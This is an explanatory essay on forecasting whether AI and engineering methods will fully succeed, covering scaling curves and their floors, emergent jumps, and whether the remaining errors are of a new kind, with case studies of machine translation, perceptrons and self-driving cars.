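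Schaeffer's argument matters for forecasting, but it doesn't make all-or-nothing scoring a bad measure. Full success usually means getting the whole answer right, and a sum with nine of its ten digits correct is still wrong. A finer score helps because it can show progress that all-or-nothing scoring misses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps in performance, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works.

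Whether progress looks smooth or sudden may depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points, or seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got bigger. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained under a continuous measure, so the scoring had not created them.

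The researchers found the same split on a multiple-choice exam after resetting the last layers of a language model and retraining it 80 times with different random seeds. Some of the resulting models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored about as well as random guessing or better. A jump in scores on an exam like this can therefore come from learning the answer format, with little change in what the model knows.

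In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some of the small ones never did. The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. These are real jumps, but in small models on simple tasks, and nobody has repeated the largest training runs often enough to know how far the result carries over.

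Both sides were partly right. Some abilities arrive suddenly in a given model, but the chance that a model acquires them can still rise smoothly with its size.

### Measuring progress before the first success

A model that scores zero on a hard test may be close to solving it or far from it. One way to find out is to make the test gradually easier, as van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford did in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). They gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped choose each token. Accuracy rose smoothly as they gave more help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra compute.

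They tried this on Delphi, a series of language models trained by one recipe at increasing scale. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored close to zero until about 10^22 calculations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 calculations upwards scored above 7%, so progress became measurable with about a thousandth of the compute. The researchers then used the third kind of hint, and only models trained with up to 10^20 calculations, to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

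This is probably the best available answer to the problem of zero scores, but it has limits. The average error of the forecasts for Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used only one seed at each scale. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also left out of their main results any family in which every model scored zero on the original test. This was sensible, because predicting another zero is trivial, but it means they mostly tested the forecasts on abilities that models did develop. To use hints as a test of early success, one would still need to know how often forecasts based on them predict an ability that never develops.

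### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and New York University fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models of up to 268 million. The predictions held over roughly one order of magnitude in model size, or about 60 times the compute if the training data grow in step with the model.

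Getting a good curve took a lot of tuning, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 did it become accurate. This is a serious problem when judging a young method, which can fail the test of smooth returns simply because nobody has yet learned how to train it.

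The main difficulty in extending a curve beyond the tested range is estimating its floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve several times to independent samples of training runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the floor varied greatly. These estimates become reliable only once the curve begins to level off.

The floor and the exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls, can be hard to tell apart in a fit, because a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor can look much like one that falls quickly towards a higher floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives an example in which leaving out the floor changed the exponent fitted to six models from one family by nearly a factor of two. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, even if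 the floor is known exactly.

Lourie's team ran into the problem when comparing two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. One version rescales the numbers inside the network before each layer's main computation, and the other rescales them afterward. Rescaling first worked better at every size they tested. When they let each version have its own floor, the other version appeared to overtake it at larger sizes, but when they assumed a shared floor, it never did. The same experiments therefore supported opposite conclusions about the long run, which is what matters when judging whether early progress will lead to full success.

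One partial remedy is to report a range of predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei, who found the large differences between equally good fits, also wrote an algorithm that calculates the highest and lowest predictions from all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. The range shows how weakly the data constrain the prediction, but it still depends on the same kind of curve continuing.

Even if we knew the exact floor for the loss, we would not know the floor for the error rate on the task itself, which matters most for full success. The Apple team sets this floor to zero in its main formula, on the grounds that perfect accuracy is possible in theory. An appendix offers a version with a lower ceiling on accuracy for tests that contain faulty questions. Because the main formula predicts perfect accuracy on any task given enough compute, its good predictions at 6.7 times the compute are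 no evidence that a method will fully succeed.

### Why an early S-curve can look unbounded

The same problem arises with any quantity that grows quickly at first and may later level off. The usual S-curve is the logistic:

y = K/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

In the logistic curve y = K / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))), x could be the number of tenfold increases in compute. K is the ceiling, x₀ is the point at which y reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Well before x₀, y is approximately K·e^(−k·x₀)·e^(kx), which is exponential growth. K and x₀ affect the early data only through the product K·e^(−k·x₀), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give nearly the same early values.

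Suppose a score starts at 1 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. After two increases, an unbounded exponential is at 4.0, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is at 3.9, and one with a ceiling of 20 is at 3.5. Modest measurement error would hide those differences. After ten increases, the three curves are at 1,024, 91 and just under 20.

More precise measurement is of limited help in detecting a ceiling early. The relative growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − y/K), where k is the initial rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. Growth has therefore slowed by only 10% when y is a tenth of the ceiling, and by half when y is half of it. Detecting the ceiling early requires measuring a small change in the growth rate and ruling out other causes, such as a temporary shortage of data.

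A forecast can also fail when the curve's ceiling is known. In one comparison, van Adrichem's team fitted an S-curve with a fixed ceiling of 100% to the scores of the two smallest models in a family on a mathematics competition. Both models scored close to zero, so their scores barely constrained the curve's steepness. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the largest model, which actually scored 12%.

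## Whether the remaining errors are of a new kind

A curve fitted to the total number of errors treats them all alike, which is one reason its floor is hard to estimate early. The alternative is to sort the errors by what would remove them. An error is of a new kind for a given method if more of the same input does not remove it because the method lacks something it needs. Such errors set a floor on the method's error rate, which may be too high for the goal. If all the remaining errors resemble the ones that have been disappearing, more input may be enough for full success.

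### Three signs

People can seldom see directly what a method lacks, so they have to rely on signs.

The most direct sign that an error is of a new kind is that its rate does not fall when the input, such as training data, grows. To check this, researchers could train the same translation system on a million sentences and then on ten million, and compare how often it gets pronouns wrong on the same test.

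An error may also be of a new kind if fixing it takes a new component, such as a store of knowledge or an extra stage of processing. This is weak evidence by itself, because more input might have fixed the same error less efficiently. Quiescence search improved chess programs about as much as searching four moves deeper, so the errors it removed were ordinary ones that would have taken a lot of computation to remove by deeper search.

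The third sign is that the error depends on something that never varied in the solved cases. Bar-Hillel found such an error in Greenblatt's chess program by leaving the opening book. Anyone can look for this sign without waiting for a bigger system, by writing two cases that differ in only one respect. But until someone tries such cases, the sign shows only that the early successes can't be used to predict how the method will do on them, and it may handle them well.

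### Rare cases can look like a new kind

Suppose a phrase occurs once in ten million sentences and a translation system needs a hundred examples to learn it (both numbers are invented). The system will need about a billion sentences. Its error rate on that phrase will hardly change as its training data grows from one million to a hundred million sentences, even though all it needs is more data.

Researchers can tell whether the remaining errors are of a new kind or just come from rare cases by deliberately collecting more of those cases. If training on a few hundred extra examples lowers the error rate on unseen cases of the same sort, the cases were merely rare. If the system only memorises the examples, the error is probably of a new kind. Much of the argument about self-driving cars is over whether their remaining mistakes are rare cases or a new kind of error. Even a rare case can make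 a method fail in practice if learning it takes more data than anyone can collect.

Faulty answer keys also cause some of the errors that remain. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), a study of how well language models identify the sense of an English word, traces some apparent mistakes to ambiguous labels and to labels that divide the senses more or less finely than the task requires. More training should not remove these errors, and they are not evidence about the method.

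### Ninety errors that shrink and ten that don't

Suppose a system makes 100 errors on a test. Ninety are ordinary errors, whose number halves with each tenfold increase in data, and the other ten remain however much data is added.

| Data | Ordinary errors | Errors of a new kind | Total | New kind as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 18% |
| 100 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 31% |
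| 1,000 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 10 | 11.4 | 88% |

The first three totals look like excellent progress. A power law without a floor, fitted to the first and third, misses the second by only two errors. It predicts 3.4 errors with a million times the data, but the true figure is 11.4.

A curve with a floor does better in principle. The exact totals of 100, 55 and 32.5 give a fitted floor of 10. But the floor would be below zero if the third total were 30, and 19 if it were 35. A miscount of two or three errors can therefore change the forecast from complete success to failure.

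Counting the two groups separately gives a much clearer answer. If the ten stubborn errors had been ordinary, about 5 should have remained after the first increase in data and 2.5 after the second. The chance of still finding ten or more would be about 3% after the first increase and about one in 3,600 after the second. So a hundredfold increase in data is enough to reveal the problem, while the total still seems to be falling at a good rate.

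This works only if somebody sorts the errors into groups before adding the data. Anyone who sorts them afterwards can always collect the remaining errors into a group that did not shrink.

### "The box was in the pen"

The best-known claim to have found an error of a new kind is in Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Fully automatic high quality translation means translation as good as a qualified human's, with nobody checking the output. In his example, a very short story, Little John is looking for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

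If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, an English reader told that a toy box is in the pen picks the enclosure at once. Neither a dictionary nor grammar can settle the choice, because the dictionary lists both meanings and the word is a noun either way. Bar-Hillel held that readers decide by knowing how big these things are, since a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

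Bar-Hillel's argument covers all three signs, although he did not set it out that way. People proposed to give the machine more of the surrounding words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start research on machine translation, argued that a reader can always determine a word's meaning from enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only of intelligent readers, and that a machine given the whole book would still lack information about the size of a playpen.

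He also gave the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", which differ in which object is inside the other, something that is the same in all the easy cases. A program that relies on nearby words will translate "pen" into French as "plume", a writing pen, both times, and will be wrong the second time.

His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, so a machine would also need a component for making inferences. He knew of no serious proposal for one.

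Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole article might contain none. Their frequency didn't matter for his purposes, because if they occur at all, a human editor has to check every page and the translation is no longer fully automatic. It would matter a great deal for a more modest goal.

He also described how early gains mislead people. A twenty-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that cuts these to about eighty seems to have done nearly all the work, but four words may still have three possible translations each. He expected the last 20% of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". The ten errors in the table above represent those few percent.

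He seems to have been right about the method of his day, which used dictionaries and rules of grammar. In 1966 a US government report found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

### What became of the error

Researchers eventually made progress by using statistics, without writing the encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which includes his demonstration as an appendix, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) concedes that coding the necessary knowledge by hand is impractical, and proposes learning from large amounts of ordinary text instead.

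Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the difference between rule-based and statistical programs with the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based program that looks at one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird. In their made-up figures, a statistical program gives the French verb for ducking a probability of 0.9 because "football" is nearby, and it needs no facts about footballs to do so. Similarly, the word "toy" might be enough to determine the meaning of "pen".

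That is a substitute for the knowledge, and a careful writer can make it fail. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998), Dreyfus rewrote the story so that John sits beside his playpen, draws with a red pen, and then finds his toy box "inside the pen". The text now contains clues to both meanings of "pen". Dreyfus concluded that we might never have good ways of talking to computers in ordinary language.

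*Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Word associations help little, because the two sentences share nearly all their words. The paper proposes using these schemas to test translation into languages that mark gender. In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to work out what "it" refers to in order to choose the right pronoun. By 2019, a language model trained on a larger set of such puzzles was solving about 90% of the original ones.

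The translation of ambiguous words improved in a similar way. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which conventional neural translation systems failed on 40 to 50% of hard cases. In a 2023 study, very large language models matched or beat the best translation systems and chose the right meaning most of the time. They had apparently learned enough about the world, and how to draw inferences from it, from text alone, without an encyclopedia or a separate component for inference.

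Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a very useful test. Farrell (2024) reports in *You, human* that GPT-4 translated it into Italian using the word for a writing pen, while Google Translate and DeepL used a word for an enclosure, such as a sheep pen. Farrell, a professional translator, doubts that those two systems have any knowledge of sizes, and points out that John might live on a farm. He still thinks Bar-Hillel was right, and that no language model will ever be large enough. In his own example, an Italian sentence about the film *Brian di Nazareth*, GPT-4 repeatedly failed to translate the title as *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. But a model could learn that single fact from text, so the example is weak support for such a strong conclusion.

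Larger tests are more informative but harder to score. One has 1,000 Chinese sentences whose obvious translation is wrong. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) gives the example of a phrase that means "destroy a division of the enemy" but is translated word for word as "eat up an enemy division". *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, beat the ordinary GPT-4o on ambiguous words. Ordinary models did better on ambiguous grammar, because the reasoning models made up context. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found no significant difference between four models on the same test, and attributes this partly to the scoring. Automatic scores are based on closeness to a reference translation, so a better but freer translation can score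 lower. Such unreliable scoring makes it hard to tell whether the error rate has stopped falling.

Standard translation tests have also become too easy. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, chose harder texts for that year's competition, which compared 60 systems. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading models fail. An example qualified only if nearly all of the models on the project's website, usually eight out of ten, failed it. Each example comes with rules for what a correct translation has to get right.

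One of them resembles Bar-Hillel's examples: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse implies a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. Words with several meanings are still one of the largest categories in the collection, along with metaphors and cultural references.

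On the 911 examples set aside for evaluation, Google Translate passed 2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, 42%. Zouhar and colleagues then showed a group of models the rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some rules give the answer away, for instance by stating which meaning of a word is correct, but the models could usually write an acceptable translation once given the rules. When the models had to write the rules themselves, they passed only 12.9%. Bar-Hillel's machine lacked the fact about sizes, whereas these models often seem to have the relevant fact but fail to use it.

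Whether that counts as a new kind of error is unclear. Stronger models do better within the same family: Qwen 3.7 Flash passed 7% and Qwen 3.7 Plus 13%. The error therefore seems to shrink rather than persist, although these models differ in more than the amount of input. The collection can't show how common such errors are in ordinary text, because people searched for them and needed about ten attempts for each one they submitted. The same is true of *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, a list that Davis began in 2016. It first covered Google Translate, then DeepL, and by 2023 ChatGPT. Davis warns readers not to treat it as a benchmark.

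Machine translation may still need Bar-Hillel's human post-editor. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked the entries in the 2026 competition. People correcting machine output came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while people translating from scratch came mid-table, at 13.3. The ranking may reflect a bias toward translations that stay close to the original, and there were no human ratings to check it against. There is good reason for caution, because five of the six general-purpose AI judges that Zouhar's team tried scored GPT-5.6 Sol above the human translators on sentences that the model mostly got wrong.

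### Parity and connectedness in perceptrons

People could only argue about whether more input would help machine translation, but two mathematicians proved that it would not help an early neural network called the perceptron.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, classified patterns on a grid of points. A set of detectors each look at some of the points and output 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold:

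ψ(X) = 1 if α₁φ₁(X) + … + αₘφₘ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise

X is the pattern, the φs are the detectors, the αs are the weights and θ is the threshold. The machine learns by adjusting the weights. Its order is the largest number of points that any one detector depends on.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked what such a machine can do if each detector sees only a small part of the picture. Some properties of the whole figure are easy to detect. Convexity, for example, needs only detectors that look at three points each, because a figure is convex unless a point outside it lies on the straight line between two of its points.

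Parity, which is whether an odd number of points are on, is not easy. Suppose there are two points, with one detector for each, weights a and b, and a threshold θ. The machine has to answer yes when exactly one point is on, so a > θ and b > θ. It has to answer no when neither is on, so 0 ≤ θ, and when both are on, so a + b ≤ θ. The first two conditions give a + b > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ is not negative, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

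The general theorem, which the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* call the most important result in the book, is that parity on n points requires order n, meaning that at least one detector has to take input from every point. In the proof, parity depends only on how many points are on, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the points, and the sum becomes a polynomial in that number. If no detector takes input from more than k points, the polynomial's degree is at most k. It has to cross the threshold each time another point comes on, which is n times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times.

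Testing for connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece, fails in much the same way. Minsky and Papert consider a long figure whose two ends can each take two forms. The figure starts in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces. Suppose the machine's sum starts 1 below the threshold, and changing either end alone adds 3. The sum is then 2 above the threshold, and the machine correctly outputs "connected". If no detector covers both ends, changing both must add 6, which puts the sum 5 above the threshold, so the machine wrongly outputs "connected". Any other numbers that give the right answer for the original figure and for each single change also give the wrong answer when both ends change.

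More training can't help, because the right weights don't exist. Bigger detectors can help, but each would have to look at many hundreds of points on a 100 by 100 grid. Minsky and Papert report that in practice perceptrons did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and that making them larger or running them longer usually didn't help much.

An early success could easily have hidden all this. Doroudi points out in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that Minsky and Papert also proved that perceptrons can detect connectedness if the figures have no holes. Small detectors can count the pieces minus the holes, which equals the number of pieces when there are no holes. Someone who had tested a machine only on figures without holes could have seen perfect scores and had no reason to expect errors on figures with them.

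The problem with parity disappears once the network has more layers. For two points, one unit detects whether at least one is on, another detects whether both are, and a third subtracts the second output from the first. For 1,024 points, the network can do this for each pair, then pair up the 512 results and repeat, finishing after ten rounds. This takes about 3,000 units, none with more than two inputs.

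Minsky and Papert had considered adding layers, and recorded their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but they called the question an important research problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, say that nearly everyone in AI took the matter as settled. They also quote two later neural network researchers, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who replied that the theorems are exactly right about one-layer networks but do not apply to networks with several layers.

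A commenter posting under Minsky's name on an internet forum disputes this. The commenter argues that more layers help only at "an exponentially high price in complexity", and that detecting connectedness would take about as many layers as there are points, but admits that there is no decent proof. This seems wrong. Parity takes little computation with the pairing method. For connectedness, a network can first find which points are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight, so 14 rounds are enough for 10,000 points. Each round takes about a trillion simple units, which is an absurdly large number, but it grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

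The comments' better point is that training may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discusses a network that learned the two-point version of parity, which has only four possible inputs, after 2,232 rounds of training. He asks whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly, and suggests studying which tasks such a machine does and doesn't learn quickly.

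### Who decides what counts as a kind

The main objection to this test is that the kind of error depends on how people describe it. *Five Generations of MT*, a chapter on the history of machine translation, asks whether it is part of the meaning of "canoe" that canoes go in rivers, or a fact about the world, and finds no clear philosophical distinction. If it is part of the meaning, a better dictionary could supply it, and Bar-Hillel's example would be an ordinary error. If it is a fact about the world, the machine needs the encyclopedia. The mistake about the nurses could likewise be called an error of vocabulary, gender or common sense.

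The counts can partly resolve this difficulty. Two people can sort the same errors differently, as long as both do so in advance. If one person's group stays the same size while everything else shrinks, that is a finding about the method, whatever the group is called. But tracking too many groups produces false alarms. In the example above, a group of ten ordinary errors had a 3% chance of looking stubborn after one increase in data, so someone who tracked fifty such groups should expect one or two to look stubborn by chance.

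Whether an error is of a new kind also depends on the method. One layer of small detectors cannot compute parity (whether the number of points is odd), but a beginner can write a program that does it by counting the points.

The test applies to a method, not the whole field, so it is much less useful to a forecaster, who is often asked about the field. It supported Bar-Hillel's correct conclusion about dictionaries and grammars, but not his extension of that conclusion to every imaginable program. It also supported Minsky and Papert's correct conclusion about single-layer networks, but not their bad guess about networks with several layers.

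Predicting when machines will translate as well as people therefore requires separately estimating how soon another method will arrive. These cases are little help with that, because engineers already knew how to compute parity with several layers when *Perceptrons* came out, while Bar-Hillel's problem took about sixty years to solve. A precise diagnosis may shorten the wait by giving researchers a better idea of what to add.

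## Self-driving cars: how the remaining errors changed

A van drove itself along a German motorway in 1987, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Engineers kept recording their vehicles' remaining errors over those 33 years, so driving is a good case for asking whether those errors were of a new kind, one that more of the same input would not remove.

### Lane keeping, 1987 to 1995

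Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, began with the expectation that microprocessors, which were getting ten times faster every four or five years, would become a million times faster within two or three decades. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2015) explains that he chose the Autobahn because it was visually simple, with no pedestrians, cyclists, crossroads or traffic lights. His computers were too slow to process whole video images, so the program predicted where the edges of the lane would appear in the next image and processed only small windows around those places. It then used its prediction errors to correct its estimate of the van's position.

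In 1987 the van covered more than 20 km of Autobahn that had not yet opened to traffic, at up to 96 km/h, its top speed. Dickmanns's website, Dyna-Vision, also describes a 1994 demonstration in which two cars drove more than 1,000 km in ordinary motorway traffic around Paris. In November 1995 one of them drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The computer controlled steering and speed for about 95% of the distance, or more than 1,600 km, but a human driver still decided when to change lanes. The longest stretch without interruption was about 160 km, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*.

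That July, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The computer only steered, and the two men controlled the accelerator and brake. Jochem describes the trip in an article that Crowe introduces in *Back to the Future* (2015). The steering program, RALPH, found the middle of the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and discoloured tarmac. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) attributes RALPH's failures to newly paved roads without markings, low sun and shadows.

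Pomerleau and Jochem hoped to improve RALPH with data from the trip, but much of the later improvement came from new components. Later cars carried lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light and so works better in shadows and low sun. They also carried detailed road maps, which did not exist in 1995. After the trip to Odense, Dickmanns also wanted new components, including colour cameras and stereo vision. Most of all, he wanted the next system to detect its own errors at every level. A car with a human at the wheel can do without this, because the human notices when something is wrong.

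Motorway driving involved no cross traffic or pedestrians, so it could not show how these systems would handle them. An observer in 1995 therefore had good reason to expect new kinds of errors in cities.

### Why 98% of the distance says little about safety

On city streets served by Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. At that rate, a human driver would have about a 1% chance of an injury crash on a 2,849-mile trip, so even a driver with ten times the average crash rate would probably complete it without one.

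Human drivers average one injury crash per 265,000 miles. At that rate, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−m/265,000), which falls to 5% at about 795,000 miles. A car would therefore have to drive about 280 trips of roughly 2,800 miles each without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than the average human driver. It would need more trips on freeways, where injury crashes are rarer per mile.

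The minivan also relied on human drivers, who steered for the 52 miles outside the 98.2% figure. Those miles could be one long stretch or hundreds of short ones. Suppose each takeover lasted a quarter of a mile and one in ten prevented an injury crash (both numbers are invented). That makes 208 takeovers and about 21 injury crashes avoided, or one every 137 miles. Without its human drivers, the minivan would then have been nearly 2,000 times as dangerous as an average driver. Raising the automated share to 99.8% would still leave it about 200 times as dangerous.

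The percentage can also hide progress. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015, Fox Business) reports that a car built by the parts supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip across the country. That is less than one percentage point better than in 1995, although the 2015 car did far more than steer. The article mentions only two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane.

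Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars still depend heavily on the driver. When AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested several of them in heavy motorway traffic, something notable went wrong every 3.2 miles on average, and drivers had to intervene in 85% of those cases.

### Other road users, 2004 to 2007

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested driverless vehicles in three competitions. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course, and the best of them got about 7.5 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in October 2005, according to DARPA (2014), so the first result was not a sign of a fundamental barrier. But the desert races had no moving obstacles, so they didn't test whether the vehicles could deal with other road users.

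The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles through a staged city on a former air base, merging, parking and taking turns at intersections. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes the winner, Boss, which had 17 sensors, including a roof-mounted lidar. Boss estimated its position partly by comparing the lane markings below it with those on its map. Programmers had written its rules for which vehicle goes first at an intersection. Boss predicted another vehicle's movement over short intervals by extending that vehicle's current path, and over longer ones by assuming the vehicle would follow the road.

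That assumption is reasonable for cars in lanes but much less reasonable for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo and its competitors later trained neural networks on recorded traffic to predict what other road users would do. Better prediction needed both more data and a new component, because recordings of traffic could do little to improve hand-written rules until engineers added a component that learned from the recordings.

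DARPA presented the six finishes as proof that autonomous urban driving was possible. It was possible on a closed course at up to 30 miles an hour. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Campbell, How and Murray drew on their experience in the competition and stressed the long-term research problems that remained.

### The forecasts of the 2010s

Some of the best-known forecasts of the following decade were much too optimistic:

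| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| US Congress, before the first race: a third of military ground vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Developers were still working on such vehicles in 2014 |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in one metropolitan area in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars for ride-hailing, in volume, by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
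| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

Pomerleau's forecasts were better. In 1995 he and his colleagues said that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, and in 2015 he said that commercially available autonomous vehicles were probably another five or ten years away. The second forecast came true in 2020 if driverless taxis count, but it failed if he meant autonomous cars that people can buy, since the systems on general sale still need an attentive driver.

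Rare events probably explain part of the delay, since a fleet may have to drive many millions of miles to encounter enough of them to learn from. Companies can stage such events on test tracks or in simulation, but only the ones someone has thought of.

### Crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human figure of 3.77. They also had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo breaks the injury crashes down by type:

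| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The cars do very well at intersections and around pedestrians, which Dickmanns had avoided by choosing the Autobahn. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a finding that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. So another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of those 88 collisions. Better software can prevent only some of these, so some crashes will remain as long as humans share the road.

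A floor would also help explain why the reduction has stopped growing. Waymo reported an 82% reduction after 170 million miles and again after 220 million. The floor, if there is one, is well below the human crash rate, so it doesn't stop Waymo from being safer than human drivers.

These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers got a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San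 Francisco. It counts only injuries there and adjusts for which parts of the city its cars use, but the gap is still large enough to be a reason for caution about any single percentage.

The human figures also leave out freeways, so the 82% is little evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on them. Another limit that analysts have raised is that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

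### Construction closures and a police traffic break

In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and the company stopped using freeways. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated the software that recognises scenes and plans routes, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway service at the end of July.

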